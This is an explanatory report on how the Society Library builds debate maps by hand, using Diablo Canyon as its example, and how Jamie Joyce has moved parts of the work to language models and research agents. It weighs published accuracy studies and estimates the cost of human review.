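# Jamie Joyce on using large language models to automate debate mapping

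## What a debate map is and how the Society Library makes one by hand

Jamie Joyce is the founder and executive director of the Society Library, a US nonprofit that collects the arguments people make about public policy and links them in large databases. Its full name is the Benjamin Franklin Society Library. Joyce, posting as JamieTheJoyce in the Hacker News thread *Mapping policy issues with debate graphs*, traced the name to Franklin's account of the Junto, the debating club that later founded the first public subscription library in the United States. She was already running the Society Library in August 2019, when the podcast Finding My Quiet Place (2019) interviewed her as its founder. She has also led the US side of Democracy's Library, an Internet Archive project to gather government documents in one searchable place. The Society Library's staff, several of them trained librarians,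 built its early collections by hand. Since late 2022, Joyce has described giving parts of that work to large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can read, write and classify language when instructed.

### The parts of a map

A debate map is a linked record of the positions, arguments, claims and evidence in a public dispute, with their sources. A position is an answer to the question in dispute, such as that a power plant should close. A claim is a single statement that someone can support or dispute. An argument is one or more claims offered as reasons for or against a position or another claim. Each item in the map is called a node, and a labelled link between two nodes is called a relation.

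A map's ontology is the fixed list of node types and relations it may use. The Society Library's ontology has more than 20 relations, according to Joyce's 2026 essay *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, which she had the language model Claude reword in another writer's style. The relations include "supports", "refutes", "qualifies", "is evidence for", "presupposes" and "makes less probable".

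Diablo Canyon is a nuclear plant on the California coast, operated by Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E). Mothers for Peace, a local group that opposes the plant, complains that PG&E tries to placate the public with assurances that the aging plant "can withstand the ground motion of any seismic event" from 13 intersecting faults around it. An analyst could draw a claim from that quotation and add related entries to the map. Only the quotation in this example is real; the other entries are illustrations.

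| Node | Type | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon should remain open. | Position | |
| A. The plant can withstand an earthquake on any of the 13 faults around it. | Claim, from the quotation | supports the position |
| B. Engineers designed the plant for stronger shaking than geologists expect from any of those faults. | Claim | supports A |
| C. Two intersecting faults could rupture together and shake the plant harder than either would alone. | Claim (an objection) | refutes A |
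| D. Ground-motion estimates from a seismic safety hearing | Evidence | is evidence for B |
| E. Claim A covers the reactors but not the roads that emergency crews would need. | Claim | qualifies A |

B and C could both be true. A reader who sees them side by side can tell that the dispute depends on whether the estimates in D account for two faults rupturing at once. That question would become another node with its own evidence and objections.

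Every node also includes a record of where it came from. Joyce described how this works in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 076* (listed by the show under December 12, 2022), the fullest account she has given of the hand method. A reader can open a node to see the quotation behind it and copies of the web pages, saved at the Internet Archive. If the same claim turns up in several sources, analysts attach all the quotations to one node. They can also attach other wordings of the claim, from a fourth-grade reading level up to a specialist's, as well as videos or graphics that express it.

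A summary of the earthquake dispute might say that the evidence suggests the plant is safe. Joyce objects to sentences like that because the reader can't see which evidence the writer means, who produced it or how, and so has to trust the writer's weighing of it. She has a similar complaint about Wikipedia, which she edits and donates to. It has one page per topic, so its editors must decide what fits and how much weight each view deserves. She thinks this works well for science and history but badly for polarised subjects, where a few editors with spare time settle what counts as fact. (She told Rutt that she was nearly banned temporarily after a fight over wording she considered biased.) A debate map has no page limit, and each claim has its own reasons for and against. Someone still has to judge what counts as a separate claim and where it belongs.

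### From a topic to a set of questions

Analysts begin by quickly surveying the broadest topics in a dispute. For nuclear energy, these include waste, safety, cost and how long reactors take to build. The analysts collect material on each topic, break it into claims and identify subtopics among the claims. They then repeat the process for each subtopic.

In *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* (2022), a blog post of lightly edited quotations from another podcast interview, Joyce listed books, scholarly articles, government and industry reports, documentaries, Twitter and TikTok as sources. The staff built their own search engines to draw on outlets with different political leanings. They also don't discard a source because of its reputation. The organisation's statement of virtues, printed in full on the You Are Not So Smart podcast page *How one organization is attempting to end analysis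 paralysis*, acknowledges that the truth may come from "a conspiratorial website, a harsh rant online" or a meme. When Rutt asked about people who believe the Earth is flat, Joyce said a collection about the Earth would certainly include their arguments alongside the counter-arguments.

Joyce's best example of why to collect claims this inclusively comes from the pandemic. The Society Library had a small one-off grant to start a collection on COVID-19, and in March 2020 its analysts were already recording claims about hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, two drugs that later became political causes in the United States. This is a good example, but it is only one, and an inclusive collection will also fill up with ideas that never matter to anyone. Joyce gave no count of those.

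Official evidence is often the slowest to find. Joyce wrote on the Internet Archive's blog that the United States has no central public repository of government documents, which are scattered across thousands of agency websites whose archives follow no common standard. An analyst may have to search several of these sites to check a single figure.

Analysts next break each source into claims. The Mothers for Peace sentence contains at least four: that the plant is aging, that 13 intersecting faults surround it, that it can withstand an earthquake on any of them, and that PG&E offers its assurances to placate people. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true, so analysts separate them before looking for evidence.

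They then cluster the claims by topic, and only then word the questions that the map will answer. Joyce's reason is that a question limits what counts as relevant. For example, starting with the question of whether California needs nuclear power to meet its climate targets leaves out people whose concern is earthquakes.

The Society Library's work on climate change shows the procedure at its largest. Analysts found about 278 subtopics that Americans argue over. According to Joyce, all of them, and the hundreds of thousands of claims beneath them, fitted under six questions:

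- What is climate change?
- Is it happening?
- What causes it?
- What is its impact?
- What could or should we do about it?
- Why has the debate lasted so long?

Joyce classes the fifth question as one about what ought to be done and the other five as questions about what is true. The questions are so broad that they would cover nearly anything a person might say about the climate, which makes the neat fit less surprising. The sixth question is better evidence for letting questions emerge from the material, because a researcher who drew up the list in advance from the science and the policy options could easily have left it out, even though plenty of public argument is about who has prolonged the dispute and why.

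After sorting claims under questions, an analyst still has to link them into arguments. People rarely state all their premises, so the analyst has to work out which claims a speaker relied on and how they fit together. Foresight Institute's *Bridging to the gap to the security field*, a summary of a talk Joyce gave on applying the method to AI safety, says it is difficult to extract a chain of reasoning from ordinary language and to link premises by their meaning.

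### Inverting, steelmanning and checking

The people who sort and reword this material have their own opinions, and Joyce said in both 2022 interviews that the Society Library uses 22 methods to counter its own bias. The one she explained in most detail comes from a CIA handbook on analytic technique, which recommends playing devil's advocate. When analysts find a claim, they write down its exact opposite and then "steelman" that opposite, or restate it in its strongest form, before anyone judges it.

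The inverse of claim A above is that some earthquake on the surrounding faults would exceed what the plant can withstand. That claim is weak on its own, so the analyst looks for the best reason anyone could have to believe it, which might be that two faults could rupture together. This exercise guards against a lopsided map and uncovers subtopics that the first survey missed. Joyce trains students in it by asking what they believe about some part of the climate debate and then having them prove the opposite.

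Joyce thinks that a garbled statement from an untrustworthy speaker may still point to something true, and that the analyst should find the accurate version. But steelmanning a statement this way can produce a claim that the speaker never made. Readers can catch this only because the original quotation stays attached to the node.

After that, analysts attach evidence to claims or label them to show why they have none. A label can mean that a search found no evidence, that nobody has checked the claim yet, or that it's too vague or too large to check with the money available. Without these labels, readers couldn't tell an unsupported claim from an unexamined one.

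Analysts never mark a claim true or false. Joyce said in *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* that the aim is to organise the views and "let people come to the truth themselves". An early fundraising page for the climate project, GoFundMe's *Great American Debate*, had promised something more ambitious, a process for reaching consensus on "what's fact and what's fiction". The maps also left out probabilities, at least at first. Foresight Institute's *Automatically Mapping Rigorous Disource*, a report of a working group with Joyce, says the team wanted to gather as much relevant information and context as possible before judging how likely any claim was. Her 2026 essay says the software can now express the mathematics of such judgements.

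Critics on Twitter told Joyce that setting weak ideas beside strong ones creates a false equivalence. The Society Library responded by publishing a policy and changing its promise from equal inquiry into all points of view to equal scrutiny of them. Joyce argues that the objections, evidence and labels around a claim show readers how strong it is. That defence depends on someone checking the claims, since a map with many unexamined claims gives readers much less to judge by.

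The human safeguards were also incomplete in 2022. Several people looked at the same content, but Joyce was still planning to have analysts label it without consulting one another, when funds allowed. Disagreements between them might reveal bias, or something one analyst had noticed and another had missed. She also hoped eventually to have two groups do the same work in parallel, one inside the Society Library and one open to the public.

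### The Diablo Canyon map

By December 2022 the Society Library had published neither its climate nor its COVID-19 collection. Joyce said that both subjects were enormous and that the analysts had not yet traced the claims all the way to the underlying data. A modest grant paid for the collection it did publish, on Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant.

This project departed from the usual order, because the question came with the commission: what should happen to the plant? At the time PG&E was due to shut its two reactors in 2024 and 2025. Analysts gathered news reports, scholarly articles, books, documentaries, television clips, websites and politicians' statements, and found that people took nine different positions. Joyce named six of the nine in the interview:

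- close the plant on schedule
- close it immediately
- keep it open
- keep it open only as a polygeneration plant, which would make other products as well as electricity
- convert it to a different type of reactor
- keep it open, but only if PG&E no longer runs it

A poll offering only "open" or "closed" would not have shown the last of these, because someone who trusts nuclear power but distrusts PG&E would have had to pick an answer that misstates their view.

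The analysts arranged economic, safety, political, environmental and ethical arguments under the nine positions. Joyce told Rutt there were about 5,000 arguments. In her 2026 essay, she gives a count of 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, drawn from over 5,000 references in roughly 8,000 hours of human research. The later count includes more kinds of node, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean that the map grew.

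Eight thousand hours is about four years of full-time work for one person, or about 82 minutes per node. That average includes all the searching, reading, rewording and linking, even the work that added nothing to the map. An analyst might spend a whole day in a government archive and find one piece of evidence, or none. The map has little more than one node per reference, which is low for a method that can find four claims in a sentence. Most likely, sources repeated one another and analysts merged the repeats, though they may also have taken only what was new or relevant from each document.

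The Society Library published the result as a searchable database, a map and an interactive document where readers can click a sentence to see the arguments for and against it. In the Rutt interview, Joyce described the project as finished from end to end. In 2026 she called the map messy and unfinished, and wrote that the mapping stopped when the grant ran out. These descriptions can both be right if the analysts completed every step of the method, including publication, but didn't cover the whole debate. In that case, a complete map would have taken more than the 8,000 hours spent on this one.

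California has since reversed its decision to close the plant, as PBS SoCal's *Diablo Canyon* recounts. In February 2026 the plant was still running, and KQED's *The View Inside California's Last Nuclear Power Plant* reported that the debate over extending its life was returning to Sacramento. Closure on the original schedule, one of the nine positions, is no longer possible, and analysts would have to recheck any argument that assumed those dates. The software keeps a history of changes to each node, but somebody has to make the changes, and Joyce concedes in her essay that rewriting an entire map by hand is a lot of work.

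## Which steps Joyce has handed to language models

In her first account of automating this work, from December 2022, Joyce described a volunteer's experiment with prompts. In her latest, from 2026, she described maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon map. She usually explains what a tool is for but seldom how it works, so the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

| Step | First mention of automating it | Furthest stage on record |
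|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Mid-2024, a grant to develop research agents | Agentic search in use, probably since October 2024 |
| Extracting claims | December 2022, a tool Joyce hoped to build | Models that collect arguments, July 2024 |
| Wording claims | No specific report | Unknown |
| Clustering claims | No specific report | Unknown |
| Linking premises | December 2022, a remark that models do it easily | Models that "model arguments", July 2024 |
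| Checking claims | May 2026, a mention of fact-checking models | Tools exist, with no account of what they do |

### A volunteer's prompts

In her December 2022 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Joyce said a volunteer had recently been writing prompts to automate different parts of the Society Library's method. She said the model did it "extremely well", but didn't say which parts the volunteer tried or how anyone judged the results. The model was apparently ChatGPT, because she was answering Rutt's question about it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks before the episode's listed date, so the volunteer could only have been testing it for days.

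Joyce didn't think a chatbot could build a whole map by itself. It takes a prompt and returns an answer, while a map needs thousands of nodes, each with a quotation and a saved source behind it. She expected the Society Library would have to combine several components. One possibility was a set of smaller models, each with its own prompt and kind of input, whose outputs would gradually build the map.

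The Mothers for Peace complaint about earthquakes illustrates how such a chain might work. One component finds the group's web page and saves a copy. A second splits the sentence into its four claims, and a third rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. A fourth files the claims about earthquakes under seismic safety and checks whether the map already has them. The last proposes relations: the group's claim that 13 faults surround the plant supports closing it, while PG&E's assurance that the plant can withstand an earthquake, which the group quotes in order to dispute it, supports keeping the plant open. Every component has to pass along the original quotation and the address of the saved page, because readers need them to check the node.

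Language models in 2022 were poor at keeping track of sources. Rutt had read that someone at OpenAI hoped a later model would footnote its answers, and he thought this would take an entirely different kind of model. He also pointed out that it is hard for an academic writer with nine similar papers to decide which one to cite. Joyce replied that a map can list every source in which a claim appears, so there is no need to choose one. Her design therefore doesn't require the model to rank sources, but the model still has to recognise, thousands of times, when two differently worded sentences make the same claim.

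At that point, Joyce wanted a tool that would take in material, break it into claims, arrange them and show analysts what research was still needed. She hoped this would allow "real time libraries" that kept up with a debate. Analysts would still do the research, and she expected that people would most likely always be involved. She also said she needed to raise more money before the Society Library could automate much more.

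### The AI safety map and the 2023 workshop

On 31 March 2023 the Society Library announced that it was mapping arguments about AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. By June it was asking experts to suggest papers, articles, group chats and positions to include. Filmer (2023), an unaffiliated fan, passed on the request in *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map*. Search engines can't reach private group chats, so experts could supply material that an automated search would miss. Filmer's post doesn't mention a language model working on the map.

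Filmer's invitation advertises a hackathon on using AI to curate, map and communicate knowledge. The Society Library was hosting it on Tuesday nights at the Internet Archive's building in San Francisco. As an invitation, it contains no results, and Joyce doesn't trace any tool to those evenings in later accounts.

A month later, Joyce presented her work in the same building at a workshop held on 10 and 11 July 2023. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, organised it for about sixty researchers, engineers and funders. The workshop's chairs, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2023), summarised two contributions from her in *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*. One was a talk about applying her method to AI safety, in which she argued that shared maps would help researchers accumulate knowledge and help newcomers enter the field. The other was a working group's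 proposal to generate debate maps automatically from text, podcasts and videos, which was one of three proposals that won the attendees' vote.

According to Foresight Institute's *Working Group 7*, the group already had a proof of concept and staff available to start on the project. A proof of concept only has to work once, on material its makers choose, and the summary doesn't specify which of the three media this one handled or which steps it performed. The fact that staff were available to start also suggests that most of the work was still ahead. Podcasts and videos would have needed extra components to transcribe the speech, identify the speakers and link each quotation to a moment in the recording.

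In July 2024, You Are Not So Smart described Joyce's current work as mapping debates about AI, partly by creating AI models that collect and model arguments from different points of view. This is the first description of models doing such work as part of a live project. The project may well be the same AI safety map, with a model now gathering some of what experts had been asked for a year earlier. Since the models do only part of the mapping, an unknown share is left to people.

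### Finding sources

Joyce's plan for this step changed more than her plans for the others. In 2022 she wanted software to identify what analysts should research, but by mid-2024 she had a grant to build software that would do the research.

Foresight Institute awarded the grant for a project called "Mapping Approaches to AI Safety via Autonomous Research Agents and AI Automated Deliberation Mapping". A research agent is a language model that searches for and reads sources over many steps with little human direction. Joyce proposed to develop such agents, improve the automated mapping and use both to explore the overlap between AI safety and neurotechnology. The announcement reports no results. The topic was probably a compromise with the funder, since neurotechnology for AI safety was one of Foresight's grant areas.

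A few months later, Joyce said the Society Library was already using agents. Posting on Hacker News as JamieTheJoyce, she wrote that it was "automating the creation of those graphs with LLMs and agentic search tools", linked to some examples of progress, and asked readers for feedback. (The item's number, 41719328, places the post around October 2024.)

Agents can survey a topic much as Joyce's analysts do by hand. An analyst queries the search engines that Joyce's staff built for themselves, reads the documents they return, notices a new subtopic and searches again. An agent can repeat these steps by itself. If it reads that two faults near Diablo Canyon might rupture together, it can search for studies of joint ruptures, then for critics of those studies, and stop when new pages add no new claims.

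But an agent can only read what is online, so a person has to scan the evidence in a policy dispute that exists only on paper. Joyce has worried about this from the start. She told Rutt that some developers of language models had asked her for the government documents that the Internet Archive was collecting. She guessed that they didn't have the documents, in which case no prompt could get their models to give answers based on them. Brewster Kahle, the Internet Archive's founder, proposed a partial remedy at the 2023 workshop. According to a summary by Duettmann and colleagues, he wanted a public AI research lab where libraries would pool government documents, climate material and "gray literature", meaning reports that never go through a commercial or academic publisher. In her 2026 essay, Joyce says that over 90% of the US government's text collection had not been digitised when she last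 checked.

### Extracting, wording and checking claims

The evidence that Joyce has used language models is stronger for extraction than for any other step after the search for sources. If the 2023 proof of concept produced a map, it must have included extraction, and collecting arguments was one of the two tasks given to the models described in July 2024. Deep Tech Week's *The Society Library*, a profile on an events site last indexed in May 2026, lists "claim collectors" among the organisation's AI tools, along with fact-checking models and autonomous research agents. It gives all three the same purpose, to process content and organise it into databases and debate maps.

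A claim collector presumably takes a document and returns the separate claims in it. The difficult part is deciding how finely to split them. In its complaint, Mothers for Peace refers to an "aging" plant, and a tool that treats the adjective as mere description will lose a claim that people dispute. Joyce writes in her essay that adding an adjective can change a claim's meaning, and that a map has to preserve the difference.

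There is less evidence about whether Joyce has used language models to reword claims. The Foresight Institute summary of the working group says the database can hold plain and technical versions of a claim, but people could have written all of them. Language models are good at rewording, so the Society Library has probably used one for this. Joyce told Rutt in 2022 that covering every form of expression would take far more automation than she had. None of these accounts mentions a model inverting a claim and steelmanning the result.

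It is unclear from the profile whether the fact-checking models mark claims true or false, which the Society Library's analysts never do. A tool that followed the analysts' policy would search for evidence and attach what it found, or otherwise apply a label, such as the one for claims where a search turned up nothing. A tool that issued verdicts would considerably change what the organisation offers its readers.

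It also doesn't name the models that the three tools run on, and neither does Joyce in the interview, the Hacker News post or the essay, apart from the apparent reference to ChatGPT in the volunteer's trial. The essay refers readers to the Society Library's YouTube videos for more on its features. The phrase "creating AI models" from July 2024 could mean that the staff trained their own models, which would fit Joyce's idea of smaller models for separate tasks, or that they wrote prompts and software around models from companies such as OpenAI. The second seems more likely, because Joyce wrote on Hacker News of automating maps "with LLMs" and the profile names only one engineer, Stephen Wicklund, who is responsible for both software and databases.

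### Clustering claims and linking premises

Analysts cluster claims by topic before they link them, and this step matters even more when software does the linking. The 5,862 nodes in the Diablo Canyon map form about 17.2 million possible pairs (5,862 × 5,861 ÷ 2), and a model would have to check each pair for more than 20 relations. Ten times as many nodes would form about 1.7 billion pairs. Sorting the original nodes into 50 equal clusters and comparing only nodes in the same cluster would cut the 17.2 million pairs to roughly 340,000. However, it would miss relations between claims in different clusters. For example, a claim about earthquake damage may support one about the cost of repairs.

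Joyce hasn't described how her tools cluster claims, but the technique was available by 2023. At the Foresight workshop, Colleen McKenzie of the AI Objectives Institute, another nonprofit, presented Talk to the City, a program that uses clustering and chatbots to organise what large groups of people say. Joyce's working group could have borrowed from work like this.

Her statements about linking premises seem to conflict. In December 2022 she told Rutt that people struggle to string premises together and see precisely how they lead to a conclusion, but that this "seems to be no problem for AI". Seven months later, Foresight Institute's summary of her AI safety talk listed the same two tasks as challenges: generating chains of reasoning from natural language and linking premises by their meaning.

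Joyce may simply have learned more by trying. The volunteer's experiment was very new when she spoke to Rutt, and Rutt was more cautious than she was. He recalled that GPT-3's causal logic sometimes became gibberish, and he thought ChatGPT was very good but imperfect.

Another explanation is that the two remarks concern different uses of the same skill. A chatbot asked why Diablo Canyon should close can produce a coherent argument because it is free to choose premises that fit together, but a debate map needs the premises that a particular speaker relied on. Mothers for Peace, for example, mentions 13 intersecting faults without stating the premise that makes them relevant. That premise may be that intersecting faults can rupture together, or that more faults mean more frequent earthquakes, and the model has to pick one from the surrounding text. If it picks wrongly, the map may contain a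 logical argument that the group didn't make.

Linking by meaning is difficult for a related reason. Suppose one source claims that the plant can withstand an earthquake on any nearby fault, and another claims only that the reactors can. A model might merge the two claims. An objection that emergency crews could lose their roads, which applies only to the first claim, would then also be attached to the source that discussed only the reactors. A tool that never merged claims would fill the map with near-duplicates.

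Foresight's summary doesn't specify whether Joyce meant that these tasks were hard for models, for people or for both. Either way, her remark to Rutt is weak evidence that software could already do the linking in 2022. The models described in July 2024 did "model arguments", which must involve some linking, but there are no published details on how they recovered missing premises.

### What Joyce reported in 2026

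In her essay Joyce describes the newer maps as "AI augmented/generated/agentified", which could cover quite different procedures. An analyst might build an augmented map with a model's help, a model might write most of a generated one, and agents presumably also find the sources for an "agentified" one. She doesn't say which maps are of which kind, or how much work people still do on each. She also gives no unit for "10x the size". If she means nodes, the new maps have about 58,000 each.

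Other passages in the essay are more modest. Joyce writes that the staff have been "tinkering with AI capabilities" until they can semi-automate their libraries and expand them. She describes the small demonstration maps that the public can browse as tests of gathering and structuring knowledge, one step at a time, which sounds much like the chain of components she had in mind in 2022. She calls autonomous research and reasoning at scale "the current task". She would consider the Society Library's mission accomplished once language models could reliably carry out the whole inquiry on their own and leave a record that others could audit, which she writes of as still to come.

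## Accuracy, human review, cost and speed

For the automated maps, Joyce's essay doesn't include an error rate, a description of how people review the output, a running cost or a time per map, and a web search found none of these elsewhere. An outsider would need them to judge how close her tools are to working reliably on their own. The best evidence comes from researchers' tests of other systems on similar tasks and from arithmetic on the size of the maps.

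### Four kinds of error

A model that maps the Mothers for Peace complaint about earthquakes could go wrong in four ways.

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | A node states that the plant has already survived a major earthquake, which appears nowhere in the complaint. | Compare the node with its quotation |
| Lost qualification | PG&E's assurance about the 13 surrounding faults becomes "The plant can withstand any earthquake." | Compare the node with its quotation |
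| Wrong relation | The claim that two faults could rupture together "supports" the claim that the plant is safe. | Read both nodes and the label |
| Missing argument or source | The map has nothing about joint ruptures, or lacks the hearing where experts estimated ground motion. | Search outside the map |

Researchers usually measure such errors with two numbers. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of items in the document that the model found. Suppose a document contains ten claims and a model returns eight, of which six are correct. Its precision is 75% (6 ÷ 8) and its recall is 60% (6 ÷ 10). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 67%.

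A cautious model can get high precision by returning only the most obvious claims. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) describes this as a blind spot in evaluations that leave out recall. Its test uses AI-written briefings on motor races, where data from the cars provide a complete list of facts to check against. A policy debate has no such list, so someone has to read the same sources as the model and draw up a reference map by hand, and even that map will leave out arguments in documents nobody found.

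Invented claims may be the easiest of these errors to control. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces Claimify, a tool that uses a language model to extract claims for fact-checkers. In the paper's tests, 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the source text. The evaluation also measured how much of the source the claims covered and whether they had lost context that would change a fact-checker's verdict. It didn't cover relations between claims, which are also necessary for a debate map.

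In 2022, Joyce didn't seem very worried about models making things up. She told Rutt that people hallucinate too, but that accuracy matters if anyone is going to rely on these systems. Her comparison with people is reasonable, but she hasn't given an error rate for her models or for the map made by hand, so readers can't tell whether the models do better or worse than her analysts.

### Documents that a model can't find

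She has done more about missing sources. Joyce's work on Democracy's Library, the Internet Archive's collection of government documents, grew out of her analysts' trouble getting official evidence. According to her speaker profile for the FWD50 conference, she first led a small team that surveyed US government documentation and identified more than 70 ways it was "challenged, broken, or not linked". In an interview with FFDW, a foundation that worked with the project, Joyce's team described using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of saved web pages, to study the condition of important datasets.

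Caralee Adams listed the project's first contributions on the Internet Archive's blog. They included US government websites collected since 2008, digitised microfilm, and 50 million government PDFs converted into searchable text. The conversion matters because a research agent that searches for "ground motion" won't find the phrase in a scanned page until software has recognised the words on it.

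Documents can also disappear after publication. The Internet Archive reports evidence that government documents on education, health and science have been removed and that millions of web pages have abruptly vanished. A map that links to a saved copy keeps its evidence, but an agent that starts searching after a page is gone may find no sign that it existed.

Democracy's Library is far from complete. The project was still inviting partners to help digitise and preserve collections in June 2026, according to the Internet Archive's blog post *Government Information Belongs to Everyone*. Better models won't fix this part of the recall problem until those collections are digitised.

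### How well models extract and link arguments

Argument mining is the research field that uses computers to extract claims, arguments and their relations from text. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that resembles the chain of components Joyce had in mind in 2022. The system finds the statements that matter in a text, merges those that repeat one another and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. It then picks the main conclusion, looks for premises that support or attack it, and repeats the search for each premise it finds, so the model never has to work out the whole structure at once. A later step proposes premises that the writer left unstated.

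The researchers ran the system with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 42 textbook arguments that the book's author had already diagrammed. It found statements with 80% precision and 73% recall, but the researchers don't say in the results which model produced these scores. Where the system found at least two of the correct statements, it got 81% of the links between them right.

These figures probably understate the system's performance. It often merged two sentences that the textbook's author had kept apart, which lowered its score even when the meaning was the same. Two annotators who judged the results as a whole gave average scores of 2.96 out of 3 for completeness and 2.92 for faithfulness to the text.

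But the arguments were very short, averaging 332 characters (about 55 words). When the researchers tested a simplified version of the system on student essays, which are much longer, its F1 score for links was below 1 out of 100. Much of that failure came from a rule that counted a statement only if it matched the reference wording exactly. When the researchers supplied the correct statements, the score rose only to 23. An older system by Gaku Morio and colleagues, trained for this kind of task, had scored 56 without that help. A debate map doesn't need exact wording, but Joyce's sources include books and government reports, so the weak linking in longer texts is a bad sign.

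The system also couldn't handle arguments with an unstated conclusion. The Mothers for Peace sentence, for example, gives a reason to close the plant without stating that the plant should close.

A model with 73% recall would rarely miss a popular argument entirely. If an argument appears in three sources and the model has a 73% chance of catching it in each, the chance of missing it in all three is about 2% (0.27³), provided the misses are independent. If the argument appears in only one source, the chance of missing it is 27%. Joyce collects inclusively to catch rare arguments early, as her analysts did with hydroxychloroquine, but those are the arguments a model is most likely to miss.

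Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, tested how well models classify relations between arguments, using material closer to Joyce's. They gave models 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates and asked whether one argument supports the other, attacks it or does neither. Two experts in EU politics had labelled each pair, and a third had settled any disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final label on 74% of pairs, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68% and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B on 64%. A small Llama model that other researchers had trained specifically on argument relations matched it on 21%.

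The experts agreed with each other on 76.6% of the pairs, but this isn't directly comparable with Sonnet's 74% because the two percentages measure different things. If the third expert always sided with one of the other two, an average expert matched the final label on about 88% of pairs (76.6 plus half of the remaining 23.4). That figure somewhat overstates the experts' accuracy, because their own labels helped to decide the right answer, but it suggests that the model was still behind. The Society Library's ontology has more than 20 relations instead of three, which gives a model many more ways to choose wrongly. It could easily label an objection about emergency roads "refutes" when "qualifies" would be right.

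Cunningham and colleagues also found that leaving out arguments can distort the picture of a debate even when the remaining ones are accurate. They scored each proposal from 0 to 1 according to the arguments for and against it, where 0.5 is an even balance. A proposal to continue an EU programme of better regulation scored 0.47 in the full debate. It scored 0.89 in Claude Haiku's summary, which kept only one opposing argument, and 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's, which kept six. The scores are rough because Haiku also linked the arguments used to calculate them, but the lopsided selection in its summary is clear from the arguments themselves.

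In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong describe the project most like Joyce's map of AI safety. They used language models to extract arguments about the risks of AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. DeepSeek and Claude worked separately on each speaker, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and wrote the final version. This produced 2,597 chains of reasoning, with about five premises each.

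To check the extraction, two doctoral students extracted arguments themselves from 30 summaries of what speakers had said, then reviewed the models' version. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and the students had found arguments that the models missed. In June 2026, when the students reviewed new output from the same summaries, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. Neither student found anything invented.

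This is the most encouraging result for Joyce, but the 98% acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy on the original interviews. Models had written the summaries, and the students didn't compare the chains with the transcripts, so they had no way to notice if a summary left out an argument, as Haiku's did in the parliamentary test. Koçak and colleagues had also refined their prompts over many rounds on this material, and they caution that other debates would need the same work.

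The students didn't review conflicts between speakers, which are the closest equivalent to "refutes" in a debate map. For those, the researchers reported how often the models agreed. Depending on the topic, both DeepSeek and Claude found 69% to 74% of the conflicts on the final list, but the two models placed conflicts in exactly the same statements only 55% to 60% of the time.

None of these tests used the Society Library's tools. The parliamentary and textbook studies also used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. Together, the tests suggest that models can now extract claims from short, clean text fairly reliably with tuning and review, but are less reliable at linking claims across a large debate.

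### How people could review a map

Joyce plans to have several people label the same material independently, which would help most with relations. She told Rutt that mismatched labels could reveal bias, oversights, or someone "intentionally trying to corrupt it". She was speaking of human analysts and hasn't described a similar check on model output.

For example, two reviewers might separately label the link between the joint-rupture claim and PG&E's assurance. If both choose "refutes", the label stands, but if one chooses "qualifies" instead, a third person decides.

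Some agreement will be luck, especially if one label is very common. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two reviewers agree on 80% of links and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. The experts who labelled the European Parliament debates scored between 0.30 and 0.54, with only three labels to choose from. Joyce's reviewers would therefore disagree often, and many of their disagreements would come from unclear arguments rather than bias.

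Her other idea, to have two groups do the same work in parallel, could help estimate how many arguments a map is missing. Suppose one group finds 80 arguments and the other finds 60, with 48 in common. The second group found 60% of the first group's arguments (48 ÷ 80). If the groups searched independently, the second group's 60 arguments are probably about 60% of all the arguments, so the total is about 100. Together the groups found 92 different arguments, so about eight are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way.

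Two models could replace the two groups at much lower cost. However, models trained on similar text and using the same search engines will tend to miss the same arguments, which makes the estimate too low.

### What a map ten times as large would take

A map with ten times as many nodes (58,620) would take one person about 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work, at the rate the hand-made map was built. So either models must be doing most of the mapping, or Joyce's "10x the size" refers to something other than the number of nodes.

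The scale is believable, because Koçak and colleagues, a small academic team, extracted chains containing about 13,000 premises, more than twice the number of nodes in the Diablo Canyon map. But size is a poor measure of progress, because software that fails to merge duplicates will also produce a bigger map.

Checking the nodes would still be a large job. The times per node below are assumptions, since Joyce hasn't said how long a review takes.

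| Assumed review time per node | Hours for 58,620 nodes | Years for one full-time reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 977 | 0.5 |
| 2 minutes | 1,954 | 1.0 |
| 5 minutes | 4,885 | 2.4 |
| 10 minutes | 9,770 | 4.9 |

Two minutes might be enough to compare a node with its quotation and glance at its links, but not to open a seismic study and check whether the evidence is sound. At a little over eight minutes per node, the review alone would take as long as the whole Diablo Canyon project.

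Without review, an assumed error rate of 5% would leave about 2,900 faulty nodes. At 1%, the share of Claimify's claims that didn't follow from their source, there would be about 590. At 20%, the share of wrong statements in the textbook test, there would be more than 11,700.

Errors also add up within arguments. If each premise independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an argument with five premises has a 23% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁵). A reader who follows a long line of reasoning through the map would therefore be much more likely to encounter an error than one who reads a single node.

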